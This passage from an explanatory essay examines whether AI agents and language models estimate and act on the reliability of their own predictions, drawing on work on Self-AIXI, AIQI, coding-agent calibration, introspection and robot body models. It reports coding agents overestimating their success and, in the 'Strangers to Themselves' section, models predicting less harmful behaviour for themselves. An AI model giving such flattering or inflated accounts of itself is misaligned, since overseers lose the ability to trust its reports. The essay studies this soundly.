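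4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that is uncertain of its own strategy while it selects each move. They compare this with human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

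*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof that uses an environment with two actions, up and down. In a simplified version, the agent plays rounds of ten moves. Each "up" earns a reward of 0.5 until the agent plays "down" in that round. The first "down" earns nothing, and each further "down" in an unbroken run earns 1. An "up" after a "down" earns nothing. Ten ups therefore earn 5 and ten downs earn 9.

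Suppose the agent knows these rules perfectly but is unsure what it would do after a first "down". Under one candidate policy, it would continue with "down" and earn 9, while under the other it would switch to "up" for the rest of the round and earn nothing. Under both policies, the agent would stay with "up" if it started with "up".

| Weight on persisting | Expected reward for starting with down | Expected reward for starting with up | Choice |
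|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 5 | Up |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | Up |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 5 | Down |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 5 | Down |

The rules are the same in every row. Only the agent's confidence in its own later behaviour changes, and that alone changes its move.

An agent's prediction about itself can also lead it to avoid the action that would correct the prediction. At a weight of 0.5 the agent plays "up", which both candidates predicted, so the weight stays at 0.5. If it did play "down", it would continue with "down", because the next "down" earns a reward of 1 and an "up" earns nothing. Similarly, a robot that expects to stop halfway up a ramp might never start, and never find out that it would have kept going.

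Meulemans and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the agent's true policy is among the candidates. Their result covers agents that plan any fixed number of steps before relying on the prediction of their own behaviour, because the environment can always delay the reward by that many steps. It also disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic sets of candidates could cause this problem. But Meulemans and colleagues chose the starting weights to produce the trap, so their proof doesn't show that such traps are common.

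Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal in the long run if it sometimes moves at random and its true policy is among the candidates. In the ten-move game, suppose a random move makes the agent start a round with "down", and it then chooses "down" again. If the persisting candidate assigned that second move a 99% chance and the retreating one assigned it 1%, even odds between them become 99 to 1 in favor of persisting. In the next round, starting with "down" has an expected reward of about 8.9. The agent still loses a little reward through its random moves, so how close it gets to the optimum depends on how often it makes them.

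### When the prediction changes what it predicts

Including the agent's true policy among the candidates is hard because the policy depends on the agent's predictions. For example, an agent might always play whichever of its two actions it considers less likely. If it predicts "up" with 70% probability, it plays "down", and if it predicts "up" with 30% probability, it plays "up". Its prediction is accurate only if it gives each action 50% and breaks the tie at random.

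Self-AIXI has a version of this problem, even though it isn't deliberately contrary. Adding its current policy to the candidates changes its predictions, which may change its choices. If its choices change, it no longer follows the policy it added.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random with suitable probabilities. They used such an oracle to construct a set of policies that contains a Self-AIXI agent built from that same set. The construction proves that an agent can have consistent beliefs about its own policy. A program can approximate some of these oracles ever more closely, but it can't calculate how close it has come, so an engineer can't simply install the construction in a robot.

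### One belief about the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, treating its actions as evidence only about its policy and its observations as evidence only about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues propose embedded Bayesian agents that instead have a single set of beliefs about possible "universes", each describing both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings.

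An agent's own action can then tell it something about the world. Suppose two robots must each either share a charger or grab it. If both share, each gains 3, and if both grab, each gains 1. If only one grabs, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. One robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the other runs the same program and will make the same choice. Otherwise, the other is equally likely to share or grab. The expected gains are

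share: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.7

grab: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.4

so the robot shares. If the chance of an identical program were only 20%, sharing would be worth 1.8 and grabbing 2.6. A robot with separate beliefs would grab in either case, because whatever the other does, grabbing pays more.

This way of choosing follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Causal decision theorists object that one robot's sharing doesn't cause the other to share. The calculation depends on the decision theory as well as on the joint belief. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it allows this kind of cooperation.

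Meulemans and colleagues' agents also need some uncertainty about their own next move, because without it they could not compare that move with the alternatives. To work out what would follow from grabbing, the robot divides the probability of grabbing and getting a particular result by the probability of grabbing. If it were certain that it would share, it would have to divide zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible action some probability, including actions it will never take.

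How the agent plans determines how much its predictions of its own actions matter. One version plans all its future actions and ignores its predictions of them. Another, like Self-AIXI, chooses only its next action and relies on its predictions for the rest. Changing only those predictions might change the second version's choice but would not change the first's.

### Predicting one's own success

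Kim and Lee mainly study a different agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future competence directly, without modeling its environment or its policy. For each possible action, it predicts a probability distribution over its return, which is the total reward over a fixed number of steps, with earlier rewards counting more. It usually takes the action with the highest average predicted return and sometimes acts at random. It can check a prediction only after the fixed number of steps has passed. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI also becomes nearly optimal in the long run if its candidate predictors include the correct one.

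AIQI estimates how variable its success will be but ignores that estimate when it acts. If it expects a return of exactly 0.6 from reaching with its left hand and 0.5 from reaching with its right, it will choose the left. It would make the same choice if it expected 0.3 or 0.9 from the left hand with equal probability, because the average would still be 0.6. AIQI therefore fails the control test for its uncertainty, although its expected success affects everything it does.

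AIQI's predictions are about its own success only if it learns from records of its own behaviour. Kim and Lee show that if another policy generated the records, AIQI learns to predict that policy's returns and may no longer act well. For example, a robot trained on a more skilful robot's records could choose a difficult grasp because the other robot usually managed it.

### Reading an agent's next moves from its plans

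Trained agents also contain information about their future actions. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much of this information an outside observer could extract. They trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. MuZero and Thinker plan by trying out moves in a learned model of the puzzle. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA doesn't plan.

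A separate network, the observer, then had to predict each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the observer was right 40% of the time when it received only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most often in its search. If mistakes on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Access to the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA helped much less, and part of that gain may have come from a more convenient description of the puzzle rather than from a hidden plan.

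As an alternative, Chung and colleagues simulated the agents by running DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned model of the puzzle, then gave the observer the result. When the model was accurate, predictions from these simulations were even better than those from the planning agents' internal plans.

The researchers then made the models less accurate, for example by shrinking them or by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves. Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they came from internal plans than when they came from simulation. Model errors can leave a plan unchanged if they don't affect which move looks best, but a simulated agent may enter states it never met in training and behave strangely there. When the observer had to predict whether the agent would step on a particular square, neither method was consistently more robust.

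These results show that a planning agent contains information about its next moves, but not whether it uses that information to predict its own behavior. MuZero searches to choose its present move, then searches again after every step and may change its plan. The 87% is the observer's accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that MuZero estimates how likely it is to follow its own plan. An experimenter could test for such an estimate by making some plans more likely to change at the next search and checking whether MuZero becomes more cautious about moves that depend on completing them.

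### Applying the anticipation test

The anticipation test asks whether a system predicts its uncertainty before errors build up.

| Agent | What it predicts about itself | Does it anticipate its uncertainty? | How the uncertainty affects its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haber and colleagues' agent | Its world-model's error | Yes, up to 40 steps ahead | Attracts it to actions with large expected errors |
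| Self-AIXI | Its later actions | Yes, in theory | Changes the value of each next action |
| AIQI | Its future reward | Yes, in theory | Not at all, since only the average counts |
| MuZero | Its next moves, in its plan | Not shown | Not shown |

Haber and colleagues' agent gives the best practical example. When no object was in view, it predicted that its model's loss would be higher if it turned around, and it turned to look for one. It expected its model to make larger errors in a scene its camera had not yet shown. Domberg and Schildbach's agents, by contrast, detect that their model is unreliable only after its predictions have failed.

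A hand-written rule, such as "expect large errors near objects", could produce similar behaviour. Haber and colleagues' network learned its error predictions from measured losses, so those predictions should change as the world-model improves. An experimenter could check this by training the world-model on cones until it predicts them well. The network's expected error should then fall for cones but stay high for cylinders.

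An agent that passes the anticipation test may still fail the content test. A large expected error may be due to an object's complicated shape as well as to gaps in what the agent has learned. The prediction is about the agent in that the error is its own, and in the main version the world-model's task is to identify the agent's own action. But the agent can't tell whether more practice would help or whether nobody could predict the object.

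Self-AIXI predicts both its actions and changes in its confidence. When it considers playing "down" twice, it also calculates how the second "down" would shift the weights on its candidate policies. In the ten-move game, it can be uncertain now whether it will persist, yet predict that it would be nearly certain after two moves.

### Can an agent have confidence in its own policy?

Limanowski and Friston use a regress argument to conclude that no agent can predict the precision of its own policies. Haber and colleagues' agent is consistent with this. It predicts its model's errors in detail, but a constant, β, sets how strongly those predictions affect its choices. β has the same role as policy precision (γ) in active inference, and the agent does not estimate it.

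Self-AIXI with random moves is a theoretical counterexample. Under Kim and Lee's conditions, its predictions of its own actions approach the true probabilities. Suppose it has two actions, chooses between them at random 2% of the time and otherwise takes the one it prefers. Half of its random moves will be the preferred action, so its predicted probability of taking that action will approach 99%. The agent thus estimates how reliably its policy produces the action it prefers, using the record of its own actions and no second policy to predict the first. The reflective oracle lets the prediction and the policy refer to each other without an endless series of levels.

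Limanowski and Friston could reply that this only forecasts behaviour, as an outside observer might, and doesn't set the precision. The designers did choose the 2% as a constant. But Limanowski and Friston argued that an agent cannot predict this precision, and Self-AIXI predicts it and uses the prediction to choose its next move. Their claim therefore doesn't hold for every possible agent, although the only exception here relies on an oracle that no computer can run exactly.

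## How language models compare

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions only in theory, but anyone can ask a language model what it would do or whether it will succeed. Albarracin and colleagues suggested in 2023 that conventional AI lacks the representations of precision on which knowledge of one's own mind may rest. Applied to language models, the claim is that they lack embodied self-precision, which could mean any of three things:

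- They have no body to model.
- They have no estimate of their own reliability.
- They have such an estimate, but it does not govern what they do.

The last two can't both be true of the same model, so a critic has to choose between them.

### Acting and perceiving the effects

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as unusual active inference agents. Training resembles perception, because the model adjusts itself to predict incoming text, and output resembles action, because people publish the model's text and carry out its plans. Embodiment can mean having a tangible body or being physically situated, which requires only that a system interacts with some part of the world. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models are embodied in the second sense.

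In 2023 these models lacked a fast loop between acting and perceiving the effects. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and most of a model's effects in the meantime never reached the next one. Kulveit and colleagues compare the model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their hair colour would help the person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better. The humanoid that matched its joint readings with the bodies in view used a similar method, and general vision-language models mostly failed at that task.

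*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* attributes the problem to how these systems learn. Developers choose the training data, language provides the framework, and vision and movement come later. Animals develop in the opposite order. The worm *C. elegans* is an extreme case, because most of the variation in its neural activity reflects a largely preset system for sequencing its own movements. Its nervous system models the movements it can make and very little of the outside world. A chat model, by contrast, has learned a great deal about the world but nothing about a body of its own. This is a reason to expect a gap in language models, though the paper does not measure one. According to the paper, nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential, and passive and active learning may produce similar representations of some domains, such as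 space.

Since 2023, much of the feedback loop between a language model's actions and their results has closed within a single task. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, lists tool use, long-context reasoning and context management among the techniques that turned chatbots into agents. A coding agent can edit a file, run a test, read the result seconds later and edit the file again. These loops have also become longer. The evaluator METR estimated that, by 2025, the length of task agents could complete had doubled every seven months for six years.

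The slower loop, in which the effects of a model's actions change the model itself, is still mostly open. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw that developers could close it by training the next model on text that includes the last one's output, fine-tuning a model on its own conversations, or updating it continuously while people use it. What a coding agent with frozen weights learns from a failed test stays in its context and is lost after the task, unless other software saves it. A robot that refits its body model after damage, by contrast, keeps the correction.

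A language model has no limbs but can still have a self-model, since the term covers models of a system's own states and behaviour. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, looked for a substitute for joint sensors in the model's internal computation. In many language models, a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The model gets no feedback about this routing during training, so it can't accurately report which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". One such model has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right. But anyone with access to the computation can look up the correct answer, and Geiping used such answers to train models to report their routing and how spread out their next-token probabilities were. The models learned this without losing other abilities.

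These reports are the counterpart of encoder readings, and they too can be accurate without any estimate of their reliability. A chat model literally has no body, but that doesn't settle whether it can represent itself. A language model that controls a robot does have a body. Lee dates such models to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to output robot actions directly.

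### Predicting success and failure

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, which is evidence against the claim that they have no estimate of their own reliability. More recent studies test predictions about whole tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

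Success is harder to predict on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 tasks that each required changes to several files. A separate run of the same model, which could read files but not run them, estimated the agent's chance of success either before the work began or after seeing the finished code. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50%.

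| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | Ranking before the work | Ranking after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

For all three models, the estimate was slightly more informative before there was any code to look at, but with only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the model saw the proposed change, which then failed. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact figures may be out of date.

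Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, which was below its true success rate. Its confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was almost no help in predicting the outcome.

Telling the estimator to look for bugs made it less overconfident. But for GPT, this lowered the estimates for successes and failures almost equally. A simple statistical correction brought the average much closer to the truth, but such a correction can't improve the ranking. With a ranking score of only 58%, a well-calibrated estimator has to give estimates close to 35% for almost every task, much as the robot reports an uncertainty of 2 cm for every movement.

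Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that learn to state, at each step, how likely they are to succeed at the whole task. They learn through a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent attempts each task several times, so the outcomes provide labels without extra work. After training, weak agents' confidence was a reliable early signal of success or failure across several environments. Haber and colleagues' agent learned in a similar way, with a second network trained on its world-model's actual errors. Poor calibration in agents without this training is therefore weak evidence that language models can't estimate their own reliability.

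### Is the prediction about the model itself?

A model could predict its failures by recognising hard tasks, without representing anything about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine evaluations of behaviour and 12 model entries. The entries included three frontier models, each run both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each of many school and university subjects. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then those of "capable AI agents in general".

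| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's real behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general didn't make their predictions more accurate, and it biased them towards predicting less harmful behaviour. Frontier models predicted the behaviour of AI assistants better than smaller models did, but were no better at identifying what was particular to their own behaviour. Giving a model its own past results didn't help much either, since a different model made better predictions from the same record.

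These results are stronger evidence against self-knowledge where models differ more from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in capability was specific to a model, because models largely do badly on the same subjects. On evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, the share was up to about 97%, so the poor predictions there are stronger evidence. The low share for capability also raises a problem for the studies of coding agents, because if most models fail the same tasks, a model can rank its own chances fairly well by judging difficulty alone.

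An experimenter could test whether an agent's estimate is about itself or the task by changing the agent and keeping the task the same, as when a robot with a loosened joint is given the same box. For example, a coding agent could lose access to its test runner without being told in its instructions. If it discovers this and lowers its estimates only for tasks that need testing, the estimates are about the agent, but if they stay the same, they were probably about the tasks.

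Some evidence suggests that language models have access to themselves that outsiders lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on the same records. But the survey also reports that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

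Sampling temperature, which makes a language model's choice of tokens more or less random, is especially relevant because its inverse plays the same role as policy precision in active inference. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later work by Song and colleagues showed that the answer relied on cues in the text that any reader could use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. This fits Limanowski and Friston's argument that an agent can't predict the precision of its own policies, though a failure in some models doesn't prove that no model could do it.

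Researchers can also test whether a model detects direct changes to its internal state. In concept injection, they record the pattern of activity that goes with a word, add it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and ask the model whether it detects anything. In the version that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes, half the trials are controls with no injection, so a model can't score well by always answering yes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes detected and correctly named an injected concept, but calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

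A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while the model processed earlier text, removed it, and then asked whether an injection had occurred. The most likely answer was "no" whether or not one had, but activity in the model's middle layers differed between the two cases.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) points out that accuracy alone can't show that a model's report comes from its internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore also requires that changing the internal state changes the report, that the effect doesn't pass through text the model has already written, and that the model represents the state as its own instead of merely putting it into words. The study has causal evidence that the state affects the report, but only indirect evidence for the last requirement.

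These experiments make it hard to argue that language models have no access to their own states. However, noticing a foreign concept is like noticing a push on the arm. It shows that an internal change can affect what the model reports, but not that the model can tell how reliable its next answer will be.

### Does confidence change what the model does?

If language models have some estimate of their reliability, there is evidence that it affects their behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this in four models that could decline to answer a question. Confidence was a better predictor of whether they declined than the alternatives the researchers considered. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity, the models' tendency to decline also changed. Changes in confidence accounted for 67% of this effect, and changes in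 how readily the models declined at a given confidence accounted for 26%.

This comes close to the intervention the control test requires, although it didn't isolate confidence completely and the decision was simple. The rate at which models declined ranged from 27% to 82%, and most models gave their confidence too much or too little weight when told what threshold to use.

Barkan and colleagues tested decisions that cost money. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could solve half of them. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

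p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = 2p − 1 dollars

If a model estimates its chance of success at 0.8 on every contract, its estimated profit averages 60 cents per contract, so it accepts them all. Its real chance is 0.5, so it earns nothing on average. A model that could perfectly predict which contracts it would solve would accept only that half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success. They lost money or failed to profit mainly because those estimates were too high. After seeing its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. But Sonnet was no better at telling which contracts it could complete. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it had become more cautious about risk but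 was still almost as overconfident.

Confidence therefore does influence what language models do in these tasks. The models resemble a robot that gives too much weight to a bad camera because its estimate of the camera's precision is too high, even though the weighting works as designed. In ordinary use the influence is less certain. Kaddour and colleagues got their estimates from a separate run of the model, so the agent doing the work never received them and could not have stopped because of them.

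### A body model that GPT-6 can query

The body becomes relevant again when a language model controls a robot. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6, a general vision-language model, to a robot arm through a system called KnowBody. GPT-6's weights stay frozen, and a separate program holds a partial model of the arm. GPT-6 can query this model before it acts, and the program revises it from later evidence.

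Writing with a marker shows why this helps. GPT-6 can work out where the ink should go, but its commands position the robot's hand, and the ink comes out of the tip. If the tip is 12 cm below the hand, the hand has to stop 12 cm above the paper:

hand position = desired tip position − offset from hand to tip

KnowBody stores the gripper's shape as part of the body and the marker's position in the grip as a temporary attachment. If the marker slips 1 cm upward, only the attachment changes. When no ink appears, the marker may have slipped, dried out or failed to make contact, or the view may be blocked. GPT-6 can choose a movement or a new camera image to find out which. RoboAda, by contrast, combines the effects of the arm and its load in a single variance.

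The process runs as follows:

1. One recording of the arm putting bread in a basket gives the program its first estimates of how the hand's movement changes the view from the wrist camera. Separate measurements supply the gripper's dimensions.
2. GPT-6 asks, for example, how far the marker's tip is from the paper. The answer is a value with its source and any known error, or "unknown" if the evidence doesn't cover the question.
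3. GPT-6 proposes a movement or asks for another image.
4. A controller with fixed safety limits checks the movement and carries it out.
5. The program compares the result with the body model. It adopts a lasting correction only after testing it on new data, and only between attempts.

A correction can also change how earlier trials should be interpreted. Suppose the robot has learned that an object doesn't move if the fingertip stops more than 1.5 cm away, partly from a trial with a recorded gap of 2 cm. If the finger turns out to be 1 cm longer than the model assumed, the true gap was 1 cm. KnowBody recalculates the gaps from the original records and suspends the rule until a new test confirms it.

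The researchers compared KnowBody with GPT-6 in an ordinary agent program, without the body model, and gave each four attempts at four tasks.

| Task | GPT-6 alone | GPT-6 with KnowBody |
|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Push an apple onto paper | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Write a digit | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The overall difference, 12 successes to 4, is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are too few trials to compare the tasks with each other. When the researchers let the system keep what it learned, it needed 29% to 53% fewer decisions for its fifth success on a task than for its first.

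The answer "unknown" is a crude form of precision, because it marks a relation that GPT-6 should give no weight. It can lead GPT-6 to look again before it moves. But Lou and colleagues tested only the whole system and didn't compare it with a version that always returned a best guess, so the results can't show how much the uncertainty contributed.

### The Munich robot that stops when unsure

In November 2026 the Technical University of Munich presented a robot that stops and waits for help when it is unsure what to do. It uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. According to the university's announcement, *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 2026), the researchers guide the robot through the unfamiliar movement and retrain it on such situations, which can reduce training by up to 20%. Each new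 skill goes into a small add-on called an adapter, so it doesn't overwrite older skills.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, from the same Munich group, explain how a robot of this kind can measure its uncertainty. The policy begins with random numbers and turns them into a sequence of movements in ten steps. At each step, a network calculates how the numbers should change. The researchers train two copies of the policy on the same data in a different order and compare the changes that they calculate:

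disagreement = average of (s ÷ (1 − s)) × squared difference

Here s is how far the process has got, from 0 to 1. The weight is 1 halfway through and 9 at the last step, where s is 0.9, so disagreement counts most when the process is almost complete.

The robot raises an alarm when disagreement exceeds a threshold based on earlier successful runs. Across simulated and real tests, the method's balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The method correctly left 81% of successes unflagged, which would mean it caught only about 63% of failures. For three real tasks, the researchers also used disagreement to choose which demonstrations to collect. With 150 demonstrations, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative.

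This uncertainty is about what to do, not where the arm will end up. If a motor has weakened but the camera image looks familiar, both copies may propose the same wrong movement. Römer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with situations that look simple but involve difficult contact.

Stopping is also a crude response to uncertainty. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that can act, ask the user what they want or request retraining. *SCALE* (2026) cites active inference as its inspiration and comes closer to it. The robot's uncertainty about its own output continuously adjusts how it processes the image and how widely it searches for a movement. In one example, the most probable movement hit a bowl, whereas high uncertainty led the robot to consider more options and lift its arm over the bowl.

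### Which part has the self-precision?

In KnowBody, GPT-6 chooses the actions but can't change the body model, which is estimated by a program that can't choose actions. Neither part has self-precision alone, because only the complete system both estimates how reliable its body model is and acts on that estimate. The same is true of the Munich method, because neither of the two copies of the policy contains the disagreement between the copies, and a third program compares that disagreement with the threshold.

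A critic could object that this makes self-precision too easy to obtain, since a robot and a supervisor who switches it off would also form a system that estimates the robot's reliability and acts on it. They would, but that estimate belongs to the supervisor and doesn't stay with the robot. KnowBody's estimates come from the arm's own movements, stay with the arm and affect its next command. Brains also divide such work between regions, and nobody requires a single region to do all of it.

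The boundary between the language model and the body model matters because an engineer can replace one and keep the other. If someone connected GPT-6 to a different arm without updating the body model, GPT-6's answers about reach and grip would be wrong, even though GPT-6 had not changed. Replacing GPT-6 with another vision-language model would leave the body estimates correct.

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) estimated a single policy's uncertainty from its internal activity. They calculated how far the current situation was from the policy's training demonstrations, using the same kind of Gaussian-process variance as PILCO. This worked about as well as comparing two policies and was up to 50 times faster. The policy therefore already contained the information but didn't use it. Its actions stay the same unless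 another program acts on the estimate.

The spread of a policy's own outputs may be a poor measure of its uncertainty. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared this spread with a separate predictor trained to recognise uncertain actions, and the predictor gave a better balance between completing tasks and asking for help. A language model trained to predict its own success would be a stronger candidate for self-precision than a policy with a separate predictor, because the same weights would produce both the estimate and the action. An experimenter would still have to show that the estimate affects the action.

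### Applying the tests

The table leaves out the stake test, which depends on what the system has to lose.

| Test | Plain chat model | Tool-using agent | Robot driven by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Weak: self-predictions fit AI models in general | Unclear: may reflect only how hard the task is | KnowBody passes for its body; the Munich robot's uncertainty is about its choice of action |
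| Calibration | Partial: ranks better than chance, but overconfident | Poor without special training | Partial for the Munich method; not measured for KnowBody |
| Control | Passes when it can decline to answer | Passes when it must decide whether to take a task | Passes for the Munich robot; likely for KnowBody |
| Anticipation | Partial: can estimate success before answering | Partial: estimates before the work are weak, and later ones no better | Partial: both can flag a problem before moving |

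The entries for a chat model and an agent may describe the same language model used in different ways. Tools give an agent more evidence about its own actions, but so far this hasn't made its confidence more accurate. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on longer programming tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Perceiving the results of its actions is therefore not enough to give an agent good self-precision. It also has to learn from the difference between the success it predicted and the result.

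Anticipation is partial in all three columns because an estimate made in advance doesn't forecast how reliable later predictions will be. KnowBody comes closest, since GPT-6 can plan to stop for a new image just before the marker first touches the paper, and to write the whole stroke without stopping once contact is certain. An experimenter could test whether this planning depends on the body model by giving the robot a marker whose tip position it has already measured precisely. If it does, the robot should stop less often before contact, even with the same paper and instruction.

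## Whether self-precision requires a body the system must keep going

The most serious objection to crediting robots with self-precision is that the robots described so far model their limbs, while the human self rests on predicting and regulating the body's internal condition in order to stay alive. GPT-6 spoils a drawing if it misjudges where a marker's tip is, whereas an animal that misjudges its energy reserves can starve. Someone who loses an arm still has a self, but nobody lives long without regulating temperature, oxygen and blood sugar.

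### Seth's argument from living organisation

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives a detailed version of this argument, although his subject is consciousness rather than self-precision. He starts from two uses of inference. The brain interprets light on the retina mainly to work out what is there, but it interprets signals from the heart or gut mainly to control them. An expected blood pressure then works as a set point, a value the body acts to reach. Seth suggests that prediction in the brain may have evolved for this kind of control, which would also explain why emotions feel good or bad while sights have shapes and positions.

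Single cells must also keep themselves alive, and some of a neuron's firing may prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Cells also continually rebuild their own material and the boundary around it, a property called autopoiesis. Computers don't do this. Seth argues that if a brain's signalling helps keep its cells alive, we can't assume that non-living silicon could reproduce that signalling.

Seth's last step uses the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. An organism stays alive by keeping itself in a small set of unlikely states, such as a body temperature near 37°C, and it can do this by minimising prediction error. Seth thinks this connects metabolism with perception, and concludes that probably only living systems are conscious. He acknowledges that researchers dispute the connection and that his case "may well be wrong".

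The argument is more convincing about human selves than about selves in general. Seth himself separates two claims. The weaker is that we can understand human experience only by considering that we are alive, and the stronger is that experience depends on living material. The evidence about neurons shows that firing and metabolism are hard to separate in brains, but not that every system that weights signals by precision must have a metabolism.

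Seth also distinguishes what a computer can do from what it can only simulate. A computer can play chess, but it can only simulate a rainstorm, and the simulation makes nothing wet. He puts intelligence mostly in the first category, because it concerns what a system does. Self-precision under the working definition belongs there too, because it consists of estimating the reliability of one's own predictions and using the estimate as a weight.

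### What multimodal models lack

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, make a related argument about language models that also take in images or video. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is a lasting model of one's own internal state. Some language models have external embodiment through robots and software agents, but Kadambi and colleagues think none yet has internal embodiment in the biological sense.

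The main example is a point-light display, about a dozen dots that mark the joints of a human body. Even newborns can pick out a body in the dots. Gemini 2.0 misidentified one such picture as a constellation. Later Gemini models did much better with the upright figure, but rotating it by 20 degrees disrupted recognition by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Models did far worse than people on moving displays.

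Newer models have replaced all those tested, and the test is only indirectly relevant to internal embodiment. Kadambi and colleagues suggest that people recognise the dot figure because they have experience of moving their own bodies. But a model might fail because it trained on few tilted dot figures, and a model that succeeded might still have no internal state to regulate. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that tests so far have focused on external embodiment, and they only propose tests of internal embodiment, such as a simulated world in which a model's energy and temperature fluctuate and it has to rest or find food even when this interrupts its task.

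The argument that chat models lack internal embodiment therefore rests on their design. The argument is reasonable, because a chat model has no energy level or temperature that it must keep within bounds while it answers.

### Is a low-energy signal noise or need?

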